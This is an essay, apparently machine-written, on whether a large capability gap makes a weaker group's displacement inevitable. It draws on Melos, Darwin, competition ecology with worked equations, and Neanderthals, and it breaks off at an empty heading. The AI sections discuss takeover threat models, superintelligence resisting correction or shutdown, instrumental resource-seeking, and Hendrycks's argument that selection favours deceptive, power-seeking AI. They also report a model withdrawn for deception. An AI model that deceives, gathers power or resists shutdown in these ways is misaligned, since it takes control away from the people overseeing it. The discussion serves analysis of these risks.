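# Does a large capability gap between groups make the weaker one's displacement inevitable?

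## The claim that a more capable group must displace a weaker one

A group with much greater skill, technology, numbers or organisation than another can often take what the weaker group has. Some writers go further and claim that it eventually must. They have made this claim about Greek cities, human peoples, animal species and, since the 1950s, people and machines.

The claim is that a large enough capability gap between two groups makes the weaker one's displacement inevitable. A capability gap is a lasting difference in the groups' ability to get what they want, whatever its cause. Displacement is the weaker group's loss of its land, resources or position, whether the stronger group kills its members, drives them out, starves them or outbreeds them. If the claim is true, building machines far more capable than people guarantees that people will be displaced, whatever the machines are for.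 Otherwise, the outcome depends on other facts that can be investigated.

### Melos and Darwin

The best-known early statement of this claim comes from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent thirty-eight ships and about three thousand heavy infantry against Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised and that refused to join the Athenian empire. Thucydides wrote the negotiations as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they say counts only when the two sides are evenly matched. Otherwise, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They say that gods and men rule wherever they can, by a law of their nature that Athens did not make and that others will follow after it. The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians besieged them until they surrendered that winter.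 The Athenians then killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

The envoys' other arguments are hard to reconcile with that famous sentence. They offered Melos an alliance under which it would pay tribute and keep its land, and they said Athens would gain by not destroying it. They would not accept neutrality, because their other subjects would see an independent island as a sign of Athenian weakness. They conceded that free Greeks on the mainland worried them little. (Athens was a sea power, so its advantage was also smaller inland.) By the envoys' own account, then, Athens tolerated independence on the mainland and preferred tribute from Melos. It turned to massacre only after the island had refused its terms.

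Charles Darwin made this claim about whole peoples in *The Descent of Man*. He was explaining the wide break between humans and the living apes, which he attributed to the extinction of the forms in between. Within a few centuries, he wrote in the 1874 edition, the civilised races "will almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races throughout the world", and the great apes would disappear too, widening the break further. Anthropologists have long since stopped ranking peoples from savage to civilised, but the prediction is still a clear example of the claim.

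Darwin did not treat such displacement as a law of nature, though. He closes the same chapter by warning against the assumption that older groups are "always supplanted" once more perfect ones appear. The newer groups may not suit every place in nature, and some old forms live on in protected sites where competition is mild. In the next chapter he repeats the journalist Walter Bagehot's remark that the peoples Victorians called savages had not dwindled in contact with the Greeks and Romans as they did with modern Europeans. A gap in civilisation existed in both periods, so something else must explain the difference. The gorilla, chimpanzee and orangutan all survive a century and a half after Darwin wrote, although hunting and deforestation have endangered all three.

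### Gorillas, sparrows and machines

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should then expect the machines to take control. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) reconstructs the reasoning: intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of keeping power forever over things more powerful than themselves.

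Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same example earlier. According to Cocke's *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026), Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on gorillas.

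Bostrom's book also contains a fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant that will help with their nests and defend them. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests working out how to tame an owl before they bring one home. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that the taming can wait. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends.

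The stories of the gorillas and the sparrows show something narrower than the claim people often cite them for, that the strong must wipe out the weak. Gorillas still exist, but they have lost any say in whether they survive. The sparrows' mistake is to fetch the owl before they know how to control it, and the story leaves open what a tame or well-fed owl would have done.

The AI version of the claim concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, includes economic, scientific and military ability in the definition. It also gives reasons to expect AI to surpass humans quickly and by a wide margin. At the board game Go, computers went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals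 to never losing one against the strongest, and one system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of learning from scratch. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting more processors, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users want it to have, but it need not be hostile. Russell compares the problem to the old stories about genies, in which the third wish is always used to undo the first two. The machine pursues exactly the objective it was given, but the people who wrote that objective left out something they cared about. Developers already encounter this problem in their own products. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1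 Astra after tests found it deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Capability and misalignment are separate properties, and the most pessimistic writers on AI treat them that way. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Its argument depends on both the claim that AI will not stop at the human level and the separate claim that a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals.

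### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for displacement runs as follows.

1. The stronger group can displace the weaker one.
2. It wants something that the weaker one holds.
3. Taking that thing costs it less than buying it, sharing it or keeping out of the weaker group's way.
4. Nothing else restrains it: no third party, no law, no scruple, no quarrel in its own ranks.
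5. All of this stays true for as long as the gap lasts.

If all five premises hold, the weaker group cannot avoid displacement. A capability gap directly supports only the first, and even then with a reservation, because a group's capability differs from the power it actually uses. The Melians risked their city on the hope of help from Sparta, which had one of the best armies in Greece but sent nobody. Athens left only part of its force to continue the siege, and the Melians twice captured a stretch of the Athenian lines before reinforcements arrived. The outcome depended on what each side had sent to the island, along with some treachery inside the walls. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This is much closer to what the first premise requires than a lead in science or wealth is, because a group with such a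 lead may still be unable to reach the place, spare the troops or act as one.

A group's capability is weak evidence of what it wants. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the standard statement of this for machines. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver does not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The thesis implies that high intelligence alone is no reason to expect a machine to become kind or to want what people have.

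The argument for the second premise is that most goals require the same means. A machine whose only task is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it stays switched on and has more hardware. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that fears of machine takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody has to build it in, because staying switched on and gathering resources are steps towards nearly any objective. This seems right as an answer to LeCun, but it establishes little beyond the second premise, because a system that seeks more resources may seek a little or a great deal, and may find them where nobody lives.

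How much the more capable group would take from people depends on the third premise, which compares the effort and losses involved in taking with those of the alternatives. Greater capability makes taking easier, but it often makes the alternatives easier too. Better ships carry settlers to empty islands as easily as to inhabited ones, and better tools can make a substitute for something that used to be worth stealing. So the size of the gap does not determine which option involves the least effort and loss. The Athenians plainly made this comparison, since they preferred a tribute-paying island to a ruined one, and the bargaining model of war starts from the same observation that fighting destroys part of what the two sides could have divided.

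Russell's position on restraint is more conditional than you would think from his gorilla comparison. He calls a future of machines in control "almost inevitable" under what he terms the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to pursue that objective. He proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and must learn it from what people do. He reports that such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and may have one to let them, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine has misread their wishes. Whether anyone can build a superintelligence this way is an open question, but a design that would keep a far more capable machine under control is a restraint of the kind that the fourth premise rules out. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* likewise describes disaster as a capability gap, with an AI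 at least as smart as the smartest human in every field, combined with two other conditions: the AI has a goal at odds with what almost everybody wants, and it resists correction or shutdown.

The fifth premise concerns time, which can help either side. After Athens lost the war in 404 BC, the Spartans gave Melos back to the surviving Melians. But a group that a stronger one has spared for centuries may lose its protection when someone finds a new use for its land.

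### What can become of the weaker group

Arguments about the strong and the weak often allow for two endings, victory and extinction. At least six are possible.

| Outcome | What happens to the weaker group | Does it survive as a separate group? | Does it run its own affairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The stronger group kills it off or leaves it unable to live | No | No |
| Expulsion | It loses its land and lives on elsewhere | Yes, if the new land can support it | Sometimes |
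| Subjugation | It stays, and the stronger group decides what it may keep and do | Yes | No |
| Absorption | Its members merge into the stronger group | No, though its descendants live on | No |
| Dependence | It manages its daily life but relies on the stronger group's goods, protection or forbearance | Yes | In part |
| Independent coexistence | Both groups persist for many generations and neither rules the other | Yes | Yes |

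Coexistence in the broad sense means only that both groups persist as separate populations over many generations, so it can include subjugation and dependence. The table has no column for welfare because the outcomes do not determine it, and a dependent people may be better fed than an independent one.

The debate about AI shows why survival, independence and welfare need separate answers. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses this alongside a scenario called "AI 2040", in which people willingly hand all power to AI systems they trust, which then run a utopia for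 them. Humans do not survive in the first future, while in the second they survive and live well but have no more control over their position than the gorillas have. Torres opposes both and complains that advocates of a handover have not thought about how it would go when almost nobody on Earth wants it.

What counts as an exception also depends on the list. A conquered people that survives under its conquerors refutes the claim that the strong must exterminate the weak, but not the broader claim that the strong must either eliminate or subjugate them. Only a weaker group that has kept control of its own affairs refutes the broader claim.

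### "Inevitable", "likely" and what a case can prove

One clear exception refutes the claim that displacement is inevitable. To count as an exception, a case must involve a large and lasting gap that the stronger group was able to act on. It counts regardless of which of the other premises failed. If a weak group survived because its neighbours wanted nothing it had, for example, the case counts because the gap existed and displacement did not follow.

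A defender of the claim can reply that where groups have coexisted, displacement has just not happened yet. If the yearly chance of destruction is a constant *p*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With *p* at 1 per cent, a group has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. Destruction is then eventually certain, even though it is unlikely in any given year. But that conclusion depends on the risk never fading. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of surviving for good is about 81 per cent. Long coexistence is therefore some evidence against the claim, and stronger evidence where the danger has visibly been falling.

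Exceptions refute the claim that displacement is inevitable, but not the claim that it is likely. Testing the second claim would require knowing how often large gaps have ended in displacement across a fair sample of cases, and nobody has such a sample. Peoples who vanished early left few records, and writers tend to pick the cases that suit them. Even a perfect count of human history, or of the many species that live side by side, would not give a probability for AI. Any two human societies need the same kinds of food, can learn each other's tools and can intermarry, so one can always absorb the other. None of this is necessarily true of people and machines.

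A case from history or biology can show why the weaker side survived or did not, and we can then ask whether that reason would apply to a machine. If a people survived because its conquerors needed its labour, the case offers little comfort about an AI that can do all the work itself. If it survived because conquest would have required too great a sacrifice, we need to find out what a superintelligence would have to sacrifice.

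## Competing species and the conditions under which both survive

No laws, treaties or scruples restrain the stronger side when plants, animals and microbes compete, so they are a good test of whether a capability gap is enough for displacement. The idea that it is enough goes back to the American zoologist Joseph Grinnell, according to Lobry (2025) in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*. In a 1904 paper on chickadees, Grinnell wrote of two species with nearly the same food habits that "one will crowd out the other", even if its advantage is slight. Biologists now use the term competitive exclusion for the loss of one species when two depend on the same limiting resource in the same way. A limiting resource is whatever runs short first and stops a population from growing.

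### Gause's test tubes

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause made the idea famous with experiments he describes in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew different species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in tubes holding five cubic centimetres of salt solution. He started each mixed tube with twenty animals of each species and kept it at 26 °C. Every day he stirred the tube, removed a tenth of the contents to count the animals, and discarded that sample. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the remaining animals sank, and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed dose of bacteria.

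*P. aurelia*, the smaller species, drove out *P. caudatum* every time. With the smallest dose of food, *P. aurelia* living alone reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* only 64, so a given volume of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. In the mixed tubes, both grew until the fifth day, when there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they needed as much food as 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, so they were using all of it. From then on, each species could grow only at the other's expense. Gause's daily sampling removed some of the animals, which left a little room for growth. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster and took more of that room, and *P. caudatum* gradually died out.

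*P. aurelia* won partly because of the conditions in the tube, and neither species was more capable in general. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum* down. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, although *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* would win where the outcome depended on how fast each species used up food, and *P. aurelia* would win where it depended on resistance to waste.

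*Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a Macmillan textbook figure, summarises the results from tubes that held both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* died out beside *P. aurelia* but coexisted with *P. bursaria*. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, which settles at the bottom of a tube.

Later experiments suggest that diet was only part of the explanation. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that *P. aurelia* swallows yeast but cannot grow on it, which casts some doubt on how much yeast benefited any of Gause's animals. *P. bursaria* also gets energy from green algae inside its cell, which make sugar from light. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, researchers grew *P. bursaria* with two other bacteria-eaters. It coexisted with them when it had its algae, but without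 the algae one species excluded the other.

Hsu, Pfab and Moeller varied the light instead in *Niche expansion via acquired metabolism facilitates competitive dominance in planktonic communities*. *P. bursaria* disappeared in darkness, where it could not survive even alone. It coexisted with its competitor at two intermediate light levels and eliminated that competitor at the brightest. Light, which the competitor could not use, allowed *P. bursaria* to survive and, in larger amounts, to win.

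### The test of growing when rare

Gause interpreted his results with equations that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American Alfred Lotka had worked out in the 1920s and early 1930s. For two competing species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species at time t, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species reaches when it lives alone. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per member when there is plenty of room. The coefficient α is the effect of one member of species 2 on the growth of species 1, relative to the effect of one more member of species 1, and β is the corresponding effect of species 1 on species 2. If α is zero, species 2 has no effect on species 1, and if α is 1, each member of species 2 takes up as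 much room as one more member of species 1 would.

Species 2 can survive if it can recover after almost dying out, when N₂ is close to zero and species 1 has grown to K₁. Its growth rate per member is then r₂(K₂ − βK₁)/K₂, which is positive only if βK₁ is smaller than K₂. This means that a full population of species 1 must take up less room than a full population of species 2 would. By the same reasoning, species 1 can recover only if αK₂ is smaller than K₁.

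If both species can grow when rare, each recovers whenever it becomes scarce, and both persist. If only one can, it eliminates the other. If neither can, the one with a sufficient head start wins. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* notes that this test is useful because it depends only on whether the rare species grows or shrinks, so the equations don't have to describe everything else correctly.

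Take two species that reach 1,000 and 400 when they live alone, and let one member of species 2 cost species 1 as much as 0.5 of its own members. Species 1 can always grow when rare, because 0.5 × 400 is only 200. Now let one member of species 1 cost species 2 as much as 0.3 of its own. A full population of species 1 then takes up 300 of the 400 places that species 2 could fill, so species 2 can grow from rarity at a quarter of its unhindered rate. Setting both brackets in the equations to zero gives the numbers at which the two populations settle:

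N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ) = 800 / 0.85 ≈ 941

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ) = 100 / 0.85 ≈ 118

If each member of species 1 instead takes up 0.5 of a place that species 2 could use, species 1 fills 500 places where there are only 400. Species 2 then shrinks even when it is rare, and it disappears. The threshold between survival and extinction is 0.4. The carrying capacities are the same in both cases, and only the harm done by each member of species 1 differs. In the favourable case, species 2 survives but loses about 70 per cent of its numbers, while species 1 loses 6 per cent.

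The test does not include growth rates. Faster growth brings the outcome sooner but does not determine it, unless something keeps killing both species, as happened in Gause's tubes. By his figures for food consumption, the two species were evenly matched, since 1.64 × 64 is 105 and 105 / 1.64 is 64. But a steady loss of a fraction m per day lowers the level at which a population settles from K to K(1 − m/r), where r is its growth rate. Gause removed a tenth of the animals daily, which by this formula lowers the level by about 13 per cent for *P. caudatum* and about 9 per cent for the faster-growing *P. aurelia*, giving *P. aurelia* the advantage.

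Lobry shows that Volterra's assumptions guaranteed his conclusion that one species must always eliminate the other. Volterra's equations required both species to eat the same foods in the same proportions. Lotka dropped that restriction in 1932, calling it narrow and unrealistic, and found that both species could then survive. He considered this closer to nature, where a great many species share their food and live together.

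Some critics doubt that competitive exclusion is a law. Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, notes that Gause never explained how much two species' ways of life had to differ for both to survive. Without such a measure, a defender can answer any case of coexistence by saying that the two species must differ somehow, so no evidence could count against the principle.

The equations have a mixed record. For *The Competitive Structure of Communities*, Vandermeer (1969) grew four single-celled species alone, in all six possible pairs and then all together. The equations described every pair adequately, and the coefficients from the pairs predicted the four-species mixture well. Hsu and colleagues had less success, with a best fit that accounted for only 28 per cent of the variation in their data. When they first estimated each species' growth separately, the equations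 failed to predict the coexistence they had seen at intermediate light. They needed a model that tracked the food itself. The equations are more useful for reasoning about conditions than for forecasting numbers, including when archaeologists apply them to Neanderthals and the spread of farming.

### How large a gap the weaker species can survive

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the conditions so that they separate the size of the gap from the amount of competition:

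ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the niche overlap, or how much the two species depend on the same resources, places and times. It is 0 when they do not compete and 1 when each species hinders the other as much as it hinders itself. The fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ (kappa) measures how much better species 1 does than species 2 under the same competition. Both can be calculated from experiments, which answers at least part of Justus's complaint. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, for example, uses the inequality to forecast the temperature at which one fruit fly will displace another.

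In terms of the Lotka–Volterra equations, ρ is √(αβ) and the fitness ratio is (K₁/K₂)√(β/α). Putting these into the right-hand side of Chesson's inequality and simplifying gives βK₁ < K₂, the condition for species 2 to grow when rare. The left-hand side gives the same condition for species 1, with the roles swapped. The example must therefore give the same result whether we use Chesson's inequality or the Lotka–Volterra conditions.

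| | Cost to species 2 is 0.3 | Cost to species 2 is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Niche overlap, ρ | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Largest fitness ratio species 2 can survive, 1/ρ | 2.58 | 2.00 |
| Actual fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂ | 1.94 | 2.50 |
| Result | Both persist | Species 2 disappears |

With an overlap of 0.9, the weaker species can survive only if its rival is less than about 1.1 times as fit. With an overlap of 0.5, it can survive a rival up to twice as fit, and with an overlap of 0.1, one up to ten times as fit. To survive a rival a hundred times as fit, it needs an overlap below 0.01. Grinnell's rule is the special case in which the overlap is 1 and any difference in fitness eliminates the weaker species. If the overlap is zero, the weaker species can survive no matter how much fitter its rival is.

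Coexistence depends on differences in fitness as well as on niche overlap. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* describes an experiment in which biologists measured how well strains of baker's yeast and a lactic acid bacterium coexisted. Differences in fitness accounted for 48 per cent of the variation, and differences in niche for about 9 per cent.

Badali and Zilman (2020) found in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* that random births and deaths can eliminate one species even from a mixed population that the equations describe as stable. The risk rises as the species' niches overlap more. A population of 118 is more likely to die out this way than one of 400, so a species that meets the conditions for coexistence on average may still disappear.

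### What introduced species have done

People have unintentionally repeated Gause's experiment many times by carrying species to new places. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced species contributed to the extinction of 261 of 782 animal species and 39 of 153 plant species. In both groups they were the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. Species that lived only on islands suffered most, because they had little experience of mammals that might eat them and nowhere to escape to.

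Introduced predators were far more likely than introduced competitors to cause these losses. Plants provide the clearest evidence about competition, since an introduced plant usually harms a native one by taking its light, water and soil. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* found no conclusive case in which introduced plants alone had driven a native plant species extinct. Introduced plants were listed among several causes of extinction for five species. Of 196 species under threat from introduced plants, only 17 had no other recorded threat.

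Introduced species do not always have the advantage. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes an experiment in which a native wildflower, starting from low numbers, could spread through stands of an introduced relative on both wet and dry soil. The two species still occur in the same remnants of oak savanna, so local exclusion has not eliminated the introduced one from the landscape.

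However, a few centuries may be too short a time to judge. In the model from *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, an introduced competitor can eventually eliminate similar native species from an area, after a long period in which their numbers slowly shift. The risk is greatest where the environment is also changing in other ways. Some of the plants that have survived so far may be slowly losing the competition. But the paper also notes that competing species have coexisted for millions of years after earlier natural migrations.

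Predators eliminate species faster than competitors do. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* identifies predation on adults, eggs and chicks as the main way introduced species have wiped out native birds. Rats, cats and the brown tree snake on Guam did the most damage. The evidence is less secure for Australian mammals. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* questions several of the usual arguments for blaming these two predators, but accepts that the losses seem to be mostly among animals of the size they hunt.

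Disease appears less often in the records. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* reports that an examination of the 2004 Red List, the international register of threatened species, linked infectious disease to 25 of 724 extinctions since 1900, or less than 4 per cent. This is probably an undercount because, as *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains, disease is hard to recognise when it acts together with other pressures.

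Competition, disease and predation all affected the squirrels of Britain and Ireland. Around the turn of the twentieth century, people repeatedly released North American grey squirrels there. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* reports that the greys spread 0.1 to 13 kilometres a year and replaced the native red squirrel across much of its former range. The two species compete for food, and greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills reds. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* records six confirmed cases among red squirrels in north Wales between September 2017 and January 2021.

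The pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, hunts both red and grey squirrels. By the time the greys were spreading, it had almost vanished from Britain and Ireland, surviving mainly in western Ireland and the far north of Scotland. *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* found that the marten's recovery since then has suppressed the greys and reversed the decline of the reds. The greys still have their competitive advantages and their resistance to the virus, but the marten now harms them more than it harms the reds. The fourth premise of the argument for displacement can therefore fail even where there is no law.

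### Natural selection and AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning to machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some kinds leave more successors than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that attract few users. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that take over human jobs, deceive people and gain power. If such systems also become more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

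*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the argument and calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that gives people the help they asked for in building more intelligent systems, but leaves them with less control because they understand the new systems less well.

Hendrycks claims that selection will make AI systems more selfish and that AI systems will outcompete people. The second claim depends on what AI systems and people both need.

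| Resource | What people need it for | What AI systems need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Food and housing | Data centres, factories and power plants |
| Energy | Heating, transport and farming | Computing and cooling |
| Fresh water | Drinking and growing crops | Cooling, in many data centres |
| Air and a mild climate | Staying alive | Very little |
| Paid work | Income to buy everything else | Income for their owners, who then run more of them |

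People and machines overlap much less than two species of *Paramecium* do. Machines do not eat, and they can run in deserts and other places where few people live. Paid work may be the most serious overlap, at least at first. Most people buy their food with wages, so machines that took their jobs could cut them off from food, even though the machines do not need it. Savings, ownership or public support could keep people fed, but the competition equations have no terms for these.

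A small overlap doesn't guarantee the weaker side's survival either. Suppose the Earth could support 8 billion people without AI, and each AI system used a thousandth of what one person needs. Four trillion of them would leave room for 4 billion people, and 8 trillion would leave room for none. In Chesson's terms, people could survive beside AI systems a million times as fit only if the overlap were below one in a million. Low overlap protects the weaker side only if something limits the stronger side's growth. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food, but the number of AI systems depends on what their owners will pay for or, if the systems ever control their own production, on their goals.

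Whether selection will make AI systems more selfish is a different matter. The population geneticist George Price, whose work Hendrycks cites, found an equation that separates selection from other sources of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is the strength of a trait in one system, w is the number of successors that system leaves, and a bar marks an average. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance term, Cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The term with E, an average over all systems, accounts for any difference Δz between a system and its own successors.

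If two equally common AI models score 0.2 and 0.6 for selfishness, their average is 0.4. If the more selfish model leaves twice as many successors, selection raises the average to about 0.47. But if developers also lower the score of every new version by 0.1, the average falls to about 0.37. Unlike the changes between parent and offspring in nature, which are mostly random, developers' changes are deliberate, so they can counteract selection and may well outweigh it.

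Developers can do this only for traits they can detect. OpenAI selected against deception when it scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because a deceptive model then left no successor on the market. However, tests that catch only clumsy deception would favour models that deceive well. Training can also strengthen an unwanted trait by accident, in which case developers' changes push in the same direction as selection.

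Much also depends on who decides which AI systems leave successors. For now, companies and their customers mostly decide, and an AI system spreads by being useful to them, much as dogs and wheat did. This favours systems that serve the buyer, who may not mind if those systems harm others. Hendrycks is right that a single cautious company may fall behind less careful rivals, but rules that bind all of them would remove that disadvantage. He also proposes limits on what AI systems may do and institutions that encourage cooperation, so he does not treat the outcome as fixed. His argument would be much stronger if AI systems took over deciding which systems to build and run next, because being useful to people would then no longer help a system spread.

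## Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans who lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago. They hunted in groups, made stone tools and had brains about as large as ours. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa and had reached northern Europe by about 45,000 years ago. The last Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Greater intelligence may have let modern humans drive them out, much as one *Paramecium* species drove out another in Gause's tubes, but other explanations also fit much of the evidence.

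### Dates, numbers and genes

Estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe range from less than 3,000 years to about 15,000. Neanderthals were few throughout. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, cite estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 individuals in total. The effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate, was only 3,000 to 3,900 and had been that low for most of the Neanderthals' history. Estimates for modern humans vary widely, but many are ten to a hundred times higher.

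Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, mostly through interbreeding between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Modern human migrants had also passed genes to Neanderthals much earlier, 200,000 to 250,000 years ago, according to evidence cited in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025). Hawks, in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, discusses the geneticist David Reich's suggestion that these migrants also brought new ways of making tools. The migrants' own lineages apparently died out, while the Neanderthals lived on for more than 150,000 years, so any gap in ability at that time did not lead to the Neanderthals' displacement.

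Amadei and colleagues sort explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four kinds: competition, environment, demography (births, deaths and population size) and interbreeding. Most researchers accept more than one.

### Culture as a competitive advantage

Competition mattered only if the two groups needed the same things. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues compared archaeological sites with simulated climates and found that Neanderthals and modern humans occupied similar niches. They attribute the Neanderthals' shrinking range to competition rather than climate.

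*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds a level of culture for each species to the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. Better tools or wider hunting grounds let the land support more people, and a larger population can maintain more culture.

Suppose that the land could support 1,000 of either group alone, and that each member of one group leaves room for 0.8 fewer members of the other. Each group can then grow when it is rare, so both persist. If better tools raise the modern humans' limit to 1,300, a full population of them leaves room for 1,040 fewer Neanderthals. That is more than the 1,000 the land could support, so the Neanderthals die out. Any increase above 25 per cent has the same result. As the modern human population grows, it supports more culture, while the Neanderthals' culture declines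 with their numbers.

Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group with more culture could displace a larger one even if the two were equally intelligent. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, or when a lead in culture increased the harm that each member did to the other group. Gilpin's co-author Marcus Feldman told Stanford News that modern humans' advantage need not have come from a genetic change in the brain (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016).

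It is uncertain whether modern humans had such a lead when they arrived. Feldman himself raised doubts a year later in a paper with Oren Kolodny, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017). It points out that the two groups' tools in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, were indistinguishable just before the replacement. The great increase in art and complex tools came during the replacement or afterwards, so contact between the groups may have caused the increase.

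### Climate

*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) tests the environmental explanation by using conditions at 123 fossil sites to estimate where else Neanderthals could have lived. Highly suitable land made up 2.2 per cent of the study area between 90,000 and 83,000 years ago and 3.5 per cent between 64,000 and 51,000 years ago. Under a stricter definition, the share fell from 1.6 to 1 per cent around 69,000 years ago and then stayed roughly level. So there was no steady loss of habitat before modern humans came. But the study period ends about 10,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared, so it misses the last cold spells.

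Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, simulated those cold spells in Spain and Portugal. Their model follows individuals who move, breed and die on a map of changing climate between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, and they ran it a thousand times for each set of assumptions. A Neanderthal population with high birth rates and plenty of usable land survived every cold spell. On the least favourable assumptions, only about a hundred Neanderthals remained in refuges along the coast. The population died out in 10 per cent of these runs and fell below 50 in 60 per cent.

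Shao and colleagues conclude that the cold could eliminate only a population that was already fragile. But they prefer the less favourable assumptions partly because the Neanderthals died out, so the model is not independent evidence that they were fragile. The last cold spell also nearly halved the simulated modern human population, which slowly recovered.

In a supercomputer simulation by the IBS Center for Climate Physics, by contrast, only competition could account for the speed of Neanderthals' disappearance, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. The cause may vary by region. In the Iberian model, the two groups lived mostly apart, which left little room for competition. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* suggests that modern humans played a more active part in western Europe, while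 Neanderthals in the southeast were more exposed to chance events and absorption.

### Small numbers

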